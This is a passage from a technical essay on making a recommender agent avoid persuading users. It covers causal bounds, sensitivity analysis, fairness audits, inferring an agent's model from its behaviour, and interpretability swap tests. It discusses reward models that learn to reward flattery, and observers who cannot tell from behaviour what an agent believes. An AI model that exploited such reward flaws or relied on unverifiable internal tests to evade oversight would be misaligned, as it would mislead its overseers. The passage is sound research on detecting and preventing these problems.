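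In the earlier case with yes-or-no opinions, 30% of users are sympathetic on the neutral feed and 70% on the persuasive one, sympathetic users stay ten minutes longer than unsympathetic ones, and the direct effect is −1 minute. If unsympathetic users on the neutral feed stay for 20 minutes, average engagement is 23 minutes on the neutral feed and 26 on the persuasive one. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 34% of users on the neutral feed and 66% on the persuasive one, so R is 0.52 for flagged users and 1.94 for the rest. The resulting bounds put the direct effect between −9.6 and +27.5 minutes. The agent correctly declines the persuasive feed, but with a range this wide it would decline almost any feed.

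Worse, the range does not narrow as the classifier improves. A perfect classifier gives −11.9 to +37.7, because the formula uses W only to compare the two feeds, and a better classifier shows a larger difference between them. A classifier that is right 55% of the time gives +1.0 to +5.2, which is entirely above zero, so the agent persuades users. The assumption about h is mistaken, since h would have to equal −26 minutes for unflagged users. Nobody can check that assumption from the data, because it concerns people with the same unobserved opinion.

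Ghassami and colleagues saw something similar in simulations with a hidden confounder. When the confounder had three categories, the average width of the range rose from 0.56 to 1.05 as the proxy went from three categories to seven. They attribute this increase to information in the proxy that is unrelated to the hidden variable. They suggest computing a range from each available proxy and keeping only the values that all the ranges share. If the ranges do not overlap and the samples are large, at least one proxy must violate an assumption.

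Sampling error widens the range further. A related analysis of 5,735 critically ill patients estimated how inserting a catheter into the heart changed the number of days survived out of the first 30. The estimated range was −2.25 to −0.09 days, which excludes zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.74 to +0.40. An agent that ignored sampling error would treat the harm as established.

### A hidden common cause of opinion and engagement

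A designer can randomly assign users' feeds but not their opinions, so something unrecorded may affect both opinion and engagement. Suppose some users also follow politics through other outlets. These users are more attached to the promoted views and spend less time on this service because they read elsewhere. If a user who sees the neutral feed has a strong opinion, it probably came from outside, whereas a strong opinion in a user who sees the persuasive feed may have come from the feed. Comparing users with the same opinion across the two feeds therefore compares groups with different shares of outside readers, even though the shares were equal when the feeds were assigned.

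In *Bias formulas for sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects* (2010), VanderWeele works out how far such a variable shifts the estimates. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?*, a study that applies the method, uses a simple version for a hidden variable U with two values:

B = γλ

B is the estimate minus the truth. For a direct effect, γ is the difference in the outcome between people with and without U who share the same action and mediator, and λ is the difference in U's prevalence between the two actions among people with the same mediator. If outside readers stay five minutes less (γ = −5), and their share at each level of opinion is 30 percentage points lower on the persuasive feed (λ = −0.3), then B is +1.5. The designer therefore estimates a direct effect of +0.5 instead of −1, so the agent persuades users.

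The designer does not know γ or λ but may be willing to limit them. Limits of six minutes and 30 percentage points, in either direction, give a bias of at most 1.8 minutes. The range is then −1.3 to +2.3, so the agent holds back. If outside readers had instead stayed five minutes longer, the bias would have been −1.5 and the estimate −2.5, so this kind of confounding can also make an agent too cautious.

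Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, derive a bound that makes no assumption about the form of the hidden variable and needs only two numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user returns the next day, these are:

- RR_UY, the most by which the hidden variable can multiply the chance of the outcome among people who received the action and share the same mediator value.
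- RR_AU, the most by which the action can multiply the chance of any given value of the hidden variable, among people with the same mediator value.

They combine these into a bounding factor:

BF = (RR_AU · RR_UY) / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1)

By the theorem, the true direct effect, as a ratio of probabilities, is at least the estimated ratio divided by BF, which gives the lower bound the rule needs. Suppose a feed appears to make users 1.5 times as likely to return by routes that avoid opinion. If both numbers are at most 2, BF is 1.33, the true ratio is at least 1.13, and the agent may show the feed. If they could be as high as 3, BF is 1.8, the lower bound falls to 0.83, and the agent does not show it.

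Instead of choosing values for RR_AU and RR_UY, a designer can ask how large they would have to be to overturn the result. Ding and VanderWeele do this for a genetic variant that raises the risk of lung cancer, partly by making people smoke more. The estimated direct effect was a ratio of 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.21). A hidden variable could reduce this estimate to 1 only if both numbers exceeded 1.72 and the larger exceeded 2.83. The variant has only a weak effect on smoking, so RR_AU is probably below 1.40. BF can never exceed the smaller of the two numbers, so if RR_AU is below 1.40, no hidden variable could explain away the estimate, however strongly it affected cancer. Reducing even the lower confidence limit to 1 would require an RR_UY of at least 8.93.

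This example was favourable because the action hardly changed the mediator. A persuasive feed changes opinion much more, so RR_AU could be large. The theorem also requires that the hidden variable did not influence who received the action. For logs where feeds were not assigned at random, *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) bounds the direct effect when a hidden variable affects both action and outcome, again using two numbers the analyst must set. It leaves confounding of the mediator to future work, so a designer with both problems would need a further result.

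### Algorithms that can refuse

Machine learning already has algorithms that act only when a bound passes a test. They are known as Seldonian algorithms: the user sets a limit on some unwanted behaviour and a level of confidence, and the algorithm either meets both or returns nothing. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, build one for a company that converts personal records into numerical summaries for other companies to use. The user picks a limit ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

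1. On one part of the data, train a candidate model that produces the summaries.
2. On the same part, train an adversary to guess a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the summaries.
3. On the rest of the data, compute an upper confidence limit for the gap between the groups in how often the adversary makes a positive prediction.
4. Release the model if this limit is at most ε. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

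If the adversary is the best possible one, the chance of releasing a model that lets some later program exceed the limit is at most δ. In practice, the adversary's strength depends on how well it is trained. On three real data sets, each of six other methods either broke the limit with a probability of at least 0.1 or predicted less accurately than Luo and colleagues' method. They count every refusal as fair, but add that an algorithm that refuses every time "is of no value".

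The test accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the sensitive attribute, which their method takes as recorded. Suppose two groups are equally large, the record puts 10% of each in the wrong group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the predictions. A true gap of 10 percentage points then shows up as 8, and the model can pass a test with a limit of 9 points. A larger test set would only make it pass more reliably. A recommender's designer therefore has to work out the range of true gaps that measurement error allows and add a margin for sampling error at each end.

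Refusal also requires an acceptable default. When the recommender declines, it shows the neutral feed, but in the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, even randomly chosen articles changed users' preferences.

### Fairness when nobody recorded race

Fairness research offers the best evidence on how bounds perform, because regulators often have to judge decisions without knowing who belongs to which group. Its causal theory is close to that of path-specific objectives, except that the protected variable, such as race, is at the start of the path instead of in the middle. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group. Path-specific fairness forbids only some of the influence of group membership on the decision. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as suppressing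 the paths that people judge unfair, such as discrimination through a proxy, while keeping legitimate ones, such as a disease risk that differs by sex.

Both definitions need the protected attribute. American lenders may not ask applicants for a car loan or credit card about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. Such estimates supported a $98 million case against a car lender. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this method can exaggerate disparities. In its first toy example, two groups of 100 people live in two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poorer one has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns each person to the majority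 group of their neighbourhood finds a gap of 100 points, because everyone approved is counted as group a and everyone rejected as group b.

In their second case, the bank favours group b within each neighbourhood. In the richer neighbourhood it approves 70% of group a and 80% of group b, and in the poorer one it approves 20% and 30%. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor finds 46. Chen and colleagues also propose a weighted estimate, which counts each person partly in each group according to the neighbourhood's make-up. This estimate gives the correct 40 points in the first case and about 18 in the second. It is correct whenever the decision is unrelated to race among people with the same proxy value.

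They then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their own race. The only proxy was the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract. The first method, which assigns a person to a group only if the probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones. The weighted estimate understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. Both methods are reasonable, but without the self-reports nobody could have known which estimate was closer to the truth.

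In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor who wants to measure a racial gap in decisions using two data sets. One contains decisions and proxies for race, and the other, such as the census, contains proxies and race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove that the two together do not determine the gap except under unrealistically strong conditions, and they derive the exact set of gaps that fit both. They conclude that the auditor should not report a single number.

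The toy cases show how such a set arises. In the second case, the bank approves 73 people in the richer neighbourhood. Group b has only 30 members there, so at least 43 of the 73 belong to group a, and at most 70 do. In the poorer neighbourhood, between 0 and 27 of the 27 approved people belong to group a. Group a therefore has between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals overall, and the gap lies anywhere between −14 and +94 points. In the first case, the neighbourhood fully determines the decision, so the gap can only be 40 points, and the auditor's original answer of 100 was incompatible with the auditor's own data.

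### What behaviour reveals about the agent's model

So far the designer has been bounding an effect in the world, but the agent's model may be wrong too. A designer who cannot read that model might try to infer it from what the agent does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can learn this way. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility in some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions, the circumstances and the results, and tries to predict which decisions the agent would reject in a changed environment.

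In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two causal models that agree on everything observable during training. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the high value. Under the first model, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An agent with the first model would therefore choose treatment 1 and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0, but no one could tell the two agents apart from records of their behaviour in training. The training data limit the advantage that the agent sees in treatment 1 to between −0.4 and +0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

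These limits are tight. Whenever their condition fails to rule out a decision, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit the same behaviour and disagree about which decision is best. Applied to the recommender, with a yes-or-no outcome Y such as returning the next day, the condition says when an observer can be sure that the agent would reject persuasion if every user's opinion stayed at m:

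P(m, Y = 1 | neutral) + P(m, Y = 0 | persuasive) > 1

The left side cannot exceed the share of users with opinion m on the neutral feed plus the share with that opinion on the persuasive feed. In the yes-or-no example, these shares are 70% and 30% for unsympathetic users, and 30% and 70% for sympathetic ones. Both pairs add up to exactly 100%, so no data on returning users could satisfy the condition. The more a feed changes opinions, the less we can learn from an agent's record about what it would do if opinions could not change.

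The medical example also shows what weaker assumptions cost:

| What the observer assumes about the medical AI | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Its predictions match the training data exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its predictions may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy for health that is positive in at least 90% of healthy cases | −0.64 | −0.82 |
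| Nothing is known about the proxy it pursues | −1 | −1 |

An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible advantage is above zero, so every row leaves both treatments open. Observing behaviour in several environments or making assumptions about where hidden confounders lie gives tighter bounds. If the observer knows that something about a variable will change but not how, no observed behaviour rules out any decision. One bound, for changes where the observer knows the new distribution of circumstances, is not tight, so an agent may be more predictable than it suggests.

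Fairness is the hardest property to infer from an agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues define an agent's fairness gap as the change in utility it would expect if a person had belonged to another group. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the range of gaps compatible with the agent's behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that an agent regards its decisions as unfair, or as nearly fair. Behaviour does constrain, at least approximately, what an agent believes about the harm its decisions cause.

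### Ranges too wide to use

The obvious objection is that a range that fully accounts for the possible error will usually include zero, so the agent will never act. Companies are unlikely to keep a recommender that always shows everyone the neutral feed. Several researchers who compute bounds agree that this is a problem. Ding and VanderWeele say that bounds without any assumptions about the hidden variable are often too wide to be useful. Luo and colleagues found existing theoretical limits on unfairness too loose to be practical, which is one reason they trained an adversary.

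Kallus and colleagues reply that a wide range is a valuable warning, and that its width measures how much a better proxy would help. In their case studies of mortgage lending and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, stronger proxies gave narrower ranges. For a rough calculation, suppose the auditor in the second toy case can also use surnames, which indicate a person's group with known accuracy and are otherwise unrelated to the bank's decisions. The true gap is still 10 points.

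| Information about group membership | Range for the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | −14 to +94 |
| Neighbourhood and surname, 90% accurate | −12 to +28 |
| Neighbourhood and surname, 95% accurate | −1 to +19 |
| Neighbourhood and surname, 99% accurate | +8 to +12 |

The first improvement removes most of the width, but the auditor still cannot tell which group the bank favours overall. An auditor who only needs to know that should pay for an accuracy somewhat above 95%, and has little reason to pay for 99%.

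The reply works here because the range uses all the information in the two data sets. It fails for the single-proxy range on a hidden mediator. That range grew wider as the classifier improved, so a designer who chose whatever narrowed it would choose the worst classifier available. The reply also doesn't help with the fairness gap in an agent's model, where further observations of behaviour leave the width of the range at 1, so a designer would have to examine the model itself.

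Sensitivity analysis carries a different risk, because the designer can narrow the range without measuring anything. In the example with outside readers, the estimate was +0.5 minutes, and the agent held back because the designer allowed for a six-minute difference between outside readers and other users. A designer under pressure to show the persuasive feed could allow for one minute instead. The range would then be +0.2 to +0.8, the agent would persuade users, and nothing in the logs would contradict the assumption. Asking a few thousand users what else they read would replace the assumption with an estimate.

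## The view that the right variables can be learned and checked

Besides survey answers and follow lists, a recommender's logs record every click, pause and comment, and a user's opinion affects many of these. Research on causal representation learning aims to infer, from such raw data, the variables that produced it and the causal relations between them. If this worked for opinions, the designer could protect opinion itself instead of a proxy, and would have no measurement error to correct or bound.

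### Recovery up to a relabelling

The usual set-up assumes that hidden variables Z, such as opinion, loyalty and mood, generate the recorded data X through an unknown function g, so that X = g(Z). The researcher sees only X and tries to recover Z. The hidden variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore. Without further assumptions, infinitely many versions of Z fit the data equally well, because an opposite change to g cancels any reversible change to Z.

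*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the standard target:

Ẑ_j = ψ_j(Z_π(j))

Here Ẑ_j is the j-th learned variable, π is a reordering of the true variables, and ψ_j is a reversible function of a single variable. Each learned variable then corresponds to exactly one true variable, but the researcher does not know which one, or on what scale. A weaker kind of result matches only blocks, or groups, of learned variables to blocks of true ones.

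The unknown scale does not affect a path-specific objective. Pearl's formula compares users with the same opinion, who therefore also share the same value of any reversible function of opinion, so the direct effect of persuasion is still −1. The scale would matter to a designer who wanted to forbid opinions beyond some level. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) point out in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that the numbers attached to a continuous hidden variable have no stable meaning even when the variable is identifiable. They prefer hidden variables with a few discrete values, such as having or lacking a skill, and prove that under mild conditions data from a single environment determine these variables up to their order.

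Mixing two variables can cause harm. Suppose that loyalty L is independent of opinion M, varies as much as M among users on the same feed and, for simplicity, has no connection with the feed or with engagement. A method might return the sum M + L and the difference M − L instead of M and L. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it, scores equally well with either pair, because both contain the same information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the internal variables of neural networks, where any reversible remixing gives the same reconstruction error. But if the designer protects only M + L, loyalty adds noise to this measure of opinion and its reliability is 0.5. The estimated direct effect is then +1 minute, and the agent persuades users.

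Even if the learned variables are perfectly separated, the designer doesn't know which column holds opinion. The order doesn't matter for a program that only predicts engagement, but a path-specific objective has to name one column as protected. If the designer names the loyalty column by mistake, the whole four-minute effect through opinion counts as direct. Swapping the columns and adjusting g gives a model that fits unlabelled data equally well, so the designer needs outside information, such as a survey. A noisy survey may be enough if it correlates more strongly with opinion than with any other variable in the model. A survey with a reliability of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.71 with opinion among users on the same feed, which would usually be enough to identify the right column. Protecting the survey answer instead of that column would leave two minutes of the path through opinion open.

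### What varied environments must supply

Most methods separate the variables by comparing environments in which something has disturbed them. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, work out how many environments a linear model needs. Each disturbed environment holds some of the hidden variables constant, and the researcher need not know which. But for every pair of variables, such as opinion and loyalty, one environment must hold the first constant and leave the second alone, and another must do the reverse. They also require data from an undisturbed environment, and changes in the scale of the background noise that differ from variable to variable.

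If each environment disturbs only one variable, the researcher needs about as many environments as variables. If environments can disturb several at once, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Six environments can satisfy the condition on pairs for 20 variables, and thirteen can for 1,000. The model then determines the causal graph, the hidden variables and the targets of each intervention, up to the scale and order of the hidden variables.

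Biologists can meet such conditions because gene-editing tools can switch off several genes at a time. A recommender's designer can intervene only through the feed, which shifts opinion, loyalty and mood together and sets none of them to a chosen value. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists other sources of variation that researchers have used, including sequences over time, several views of the same object, and pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention. All of them still require the variables to change separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a method that learns from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method recovers some combination of the two rather than either one alone. Armstrong and Gorman had the same problem with the flashy mace, because no player in their data had the new knowledge but still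 ranked the weapons the old way.

A method can fail to recover the right variables even when the data appear to meet its theoretical conditions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel, a box with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and a camera. Apart from noise, five settings determine each image: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. They gave one method 60,000 images, with a separate intervention on each setting, as its theory requires. The average correlation between recovered and true settings was 0.285, compared with 0.891 on simulated images without noise. On the real images, five runs from different random starts also produced very different causal graphs.

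Methods from two other families did not recover the settings consistently either. One of them failed to separate the two polariser angles even though a sensor reading in its data tracked one angle almost perfectly. A simple supervised model trained on images labelled with the true settings could predict the settings reliably from new images, so the images contained the information and the difficulty was finding it without labels. Gamella and colleagues note that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, but that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones. Opinions are harder to recover than the tunnel's settings, and nobody has true labels for them.

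### Removing an unwanted variable from a reward

Removing bias from a reward model does not require recovering every variable. A reward model is a program that learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer, and developers use one to train many language models. If labellers tend to choose long or flattering answers, the program learns to reward length or flattery. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, divide the hidden variables behind a text into a spurious group Z_S and a wanted group Z_C, and compute the reward from Z_C alone.

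They assume that a reversible function turns the hidden variables into the text, and that the researcher has a surrogate S for the unwanted property, such as the length of the answer. Z_S contains the hidden variables that depend on S, and Z_C contains those that do not. Their main assumption is that S influences Z_S enough that any event involving Z_S has different probabilities under at least two values of S.

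Their theorem states that a model of this form that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S will recover Z_C up to a reversible transformation. The proof is by contradiction:

1. The learned version of Z_C is independent of S, so any event defined by it has the same probability at every value of S.
2. If the learned version contained part of Z_S, some of those events would involve Z_S.
3. By the assumption, the probability of such an event would change with S, which contradicts step 1.

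The theorem recovers Z_C as a block, without separating the variables inside it. That is enough for a reward model, which may use everything in the block. The surrogate provides the label for the block.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases with no surrogate, using differences between labellers. If each labeller's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and these functions vary enough, the data determine the block of variables that all labellers share. This block contains exactly the wanted variables if every labeller responds to all of them and no spurious variable influences every labeller. If all labellers like flattery, for example, the second condition fails and the method keeps flattery in the block.

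On synthetic data, where they knew the hidden variables, the learned and true versions of Z_C predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83 (1 would be perfect). For a test on text, they used questions in which the user suggests an answer. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the correct answers when the user was right and 20% of the incorrect answers when the user was wrong. They then changed these proportions in the test data so that the phrase no longer indicated a correct answer.

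| Reward model | Worst accuracy, flattery test | Worst accuracy, shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the wanted variables only | 63% | 60% |
| Trained with a penalty for depending on S | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

In the shoe reviews, the training data linked colour with praise and size with complaints. A reward model that used both groups of learned variables scored 0.42 on a measure of bias towards these concepts, while one that used only Z_C scored 0.15. The improvement over ordinary training is large, but 60% accuracy is still modest for a choice between two answers. The researchers had also inserted the flattering phrase themselves, so they knew exactly which answers contained it.

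This method sorts variables by whether they depend on S, which makes it hard to use for a protected mediator. If the recommender's designer chose the feed as S, Z_C would exclude everything the feed changes, including loyalty that the agent is allowed to build. A reward computed from Z_C would then be the same on average for both feeds. If the designer chose an opinion survey as S instead, Z_C would exclude everything that correlates with the survey, which might again include loyalty.

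Independence from a surrogate may also be the wrong rule. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) considers predicting patient outcomes at several hospitals. A disease causes symptoms, biomarkers share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond both to the disease and to its unrecorded severity. Each pattern calls for a different rule about what should stay constant across hospitals, and enforcing the wrong rule discards information the prediction needs. The paper's method tries three rules at once and shifts weight to the one a representation can satisfy while still predicting well. It recovered the true structure in synthetic tests, but it requires hospitals that differ in enough ways to tell the rules apart.

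### Swapping activations

A designer may not have to learn the variables from scratch. A network trained to predict engagement may already represent opinion somewhere in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of networks, have a way to test whether an internal feature plays a variable's causal role. It comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a feature that might correspond to one of its variables, and does the following:

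1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Copy the feature's value from the source run into the base run, and leave the other activations alone.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

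Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and an algorithm for the same task has a variable for carrying the one. The base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the network's answer from 91 to 81.

The same operation would give the designer a path-specific objective. The designer runs the network on a user with the persuasive feed and again with the neutral feed, then copies the opinion feature from the neutral run into the persuasive one. The network's output is then its estimate of Y(a, M(ā)), the engagement from the persuasive feed with opinion held at its default. This connection is an inference, since the work on causal abstraction does not discuss path-specific objectives. The method depends on the network's opinion variable matching the user's actual opinion, which a swap inside the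 network cannot test.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often read too much into tests like these. They sort questions by Pearl's "ladder" of causal evidence. A classifier that predicts opinion from the activations shows only a correlation. A swap shows that changing a feature changes the output on average over the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the network has no other way to produce the same output, or what would have happened on one particular input under a change that nobody made. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to unsettled terminology more than to unreliable findings.

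Joshi and colleagues propose requiring identifiability, so that researchers state which alternative explanations the evidence leaves open. The tolerable amount of ambiguity depends on the task. Steering a model towards politeness may require identifying only a block of related variables, while editing one fact requires identifying an individual variable. By that standard, a path-specific objective needs opinion separated from every variable the agent may use. Some researchers object that a method that works needs no such theory. Joshi and colleagues answer that edits to a model's knowledge often fail when someone rephrases the question, and that classifiers of internal features fail on new kinds of data. With an identifiability result, the user would know which assumption to check before relying on the method.

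### Tests that almost anything can pass

A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that a few coordinates encode the variable. They train this map to make the swaps succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under assumptions plausible for language models, the test is trivial if the map's flexibility is unlimited, because any algorithm that solves the task then matches any network that solves it.

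The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has a setting that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore read both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to produce that answer, so the test attributes the map's computation to the network.

This also happens in experiments. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after text that introduced Juana and Kristi. Untrained models could not do the task, but with a flexible map they scored 100% on the swap test. On a simpler task about whether pairs of numbers were equal, small untrained networks passed more than 80% of the swaps.

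In the recommender, such a map could fit contradictory accounts of opinion. Let U be what the network knows about a user's opinion apart from the feed's effect, so that M = 2A + U. The algorithm

Y = (3 − 2b)A + bM + (2 − b)U

gives the same predictions for every value of b, because it always simplifies to 3A + 2U. As in the earlier case where opinions had no random variation, b = 2 gives persuasion a direct effect of −1 and b = 0 gives 3. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a flexible enough map would make the same network pass the test for both algorithms, and the designer's choice of algorithm would decide what the agent does.

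The natural response is to allow only linear maps. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues list evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so a linear test might miss a real variable.

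Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd grammar rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A language model has one direction in its activations that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can join the two so that swapping "gender" changes the verb, even though the model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper proves that such a map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations, the most common kind of map.

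They found the same problem with the carry in addition, which researchers had considered a plausible real variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation passed the swap test for carrying the one. Changing the two dimensions found with this map could control the answer, but the model hardly relied on them. With both deleted, it still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random dimensions made no difference.

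Deleting a candidate feature is therefore a useful second check on whether it represents opinion. If the model predicts engagement just as well without the feature, it probably doesn't use that feature. The check is not conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for deleted parts. Plotting the model's output across the two dimensions also helps. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the one that controlled the verb, but in both spurious cases the two directions were at right angles.

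### A representation that drops what matters

The best evidence against relying on learned variables comes from a paper on health records, *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026). A record may contain thousands of diagnoses, laboratory values and survey answers, and researchers often compress it into a few learned dimensions before adjusting for confounding. Cao examines when this is safe. In the analysis, the mediator is recorded without error, while the learned representation replaces the covariates, the background facts that may influence action, mediator and outcome together. A recommender's designer who summarises users' histories this way faces the same risk, even with a perfect record of their opinions.

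Let W be the full set of covariates being summarized. Cao calls a training objective "covariate-only" if its value depends only on the distribution of W. Examples include reconstruction error and any penalty that concerns only how the covariates behave. The theorem shows that for every learned summary that loses some information, there are three possible worlds with the same distribution of W. The summary is sufficient in the first, gives the wrong average outcome under treatment in the second, and gives the wrong indirect effect in the third. A covariate-only objective has the same value in all three, so it cannot certify that the summary is sufficient.

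Two of the worlds from the proof show why. Let ρ be a part of W that the summary drops, and let a coin flip decide the action A.

| | Mediator | Outcome | True indirect effect | Estimate using the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient summary | M = A + noise | Y = M + noise | 1 | 1 |
| Insufficient summary | M = A + ρ + noise | Y = M + ρ + noise | 1 | More than 1 |

The covariates look the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in whether ρ affects the mediator and the outcome, and we cannot detect that difference by studying W alone. The only summaries that are safe in every world keep all the information and therefore provide no compression.

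Cao then calculates the size of the error in a linear model. Suppose the summary drops a variable R with variance s², and each unit of R adds g to the action, d to the mediator and l to the outcome. As before, α is the action's effect on the mediator and β the mediator's effect on the outcome. An analyst who adjusts only for the summary estimates these as

α̃ = α + dk

β̃ = β + ldv / (d²v + σ_M²)

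where σ_A² and σ_M² are the variances of the remaining noise in the action and the mediator, and

k = gs² / (g²s² + σ_A²)

v = s²σ_A² / (g²s² + σ_A²)

The number k is the average change in R associated with a one-unit increase in the action, and v is the variance of R given the action. The bias of the indirect effect is α̃β̃ − αβ, and the bias of the total effect is (l + βd)k.

If the designer assigns feeds at random, g and k are zero and the total effect is correct, but β̃ can still be wrong, as with the outside readers in the two-feed example. Suppose the amount of outside reading, R, has a variance of 1, and each unit raises opinion by one point and lowers engagement by 1.5 minutes. If the remaining variance in opinion is also 1, then β̃ is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The indirect effect therefore appears to be 2.5 minutes instead of 4, and the estimated direct effect is again +0.5.

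Improving the reconstruction does not limit this bias. Dropping R raises the smallest possible reconstruction error by s². If R had a variance of 0.01 and ten times the effect on both opinion and engagement, the bias would be the same, but the increase in reconstruction error would be a hundred times smaller. Cao proves more generally that this increase can be arbitrarily small while the bias is arbitrarily large. The typical danger is a rare diagnosis that strongly affects both treatment and early response, since dropping it from a compressed summary adds little reconstruction error.

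### Cao's simulation

The simulated records have 61 covariates: 20 laboratory values, 31 diagnosis codes and 10 survey items. Four underlying factors generate all of them except one diagnosis code, which 10% of patients carry independently of the rest. This code makes treatment more likely, raises the mediator and lowers the outcome. It also affects an intermediate confounder, which has the same role as loyalty in the recommender. Because of this confounder, Cao estimates interventional effects. Variational autoencoders compressed each kind of record to four dimensions and lost the rare code.

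The table gives averages over 200 simulated data sets of 3,000 patients each. Coverage refers to the 95% intervals for the indirect effect.

| Strength of the lost code | Bias of indirect effect | Coverage | Bias of direct effect | Bias of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | 95% | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 81% | −0.045 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 1.5% | −0.181 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0% | −0.498 | −0.016 |

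The total effect was almost correct throughout, so a designer who checked the summary by predicting each action's overall results would have noticed nothing wrong. The error was in how the effect was divided between the two paths, which is what a path-specific objective uses. With 1,000 patients the biases were similar, but the intervals were wider, so coverage was higher (37.5% at strength 1).

The estimated direct effect was too low, so this error would have made an agent more cautious. The simulation's coefficients imply a true direct effect of about +0.57, and at strength 2 the bias removes most of it. Like outside reading in the recommender, the lost code raises the mediator and lowers the outcome. But the treatment here lowers the mediator, whereas the persuasive feed raises opinion, so the two errors have opposite signs. A designer who does not know what the summary has lost cannot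 tell which case applies.

Reconstruction error predicted the bias poorly. At strength 1, a summary with one dimension for each kind of record had the highest reconstruction error, 31.0, and the smallest bias, 0.076. With four dimensions, the error fell to 18.6 but the bias rose to 0.186. With eight, the error was 18.5 and the bias was 0.127. Training the autoencoder on separate data made no difference, nor did replacing it with principal components, a standard linear compression method.

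### Detecting and repairing the loss

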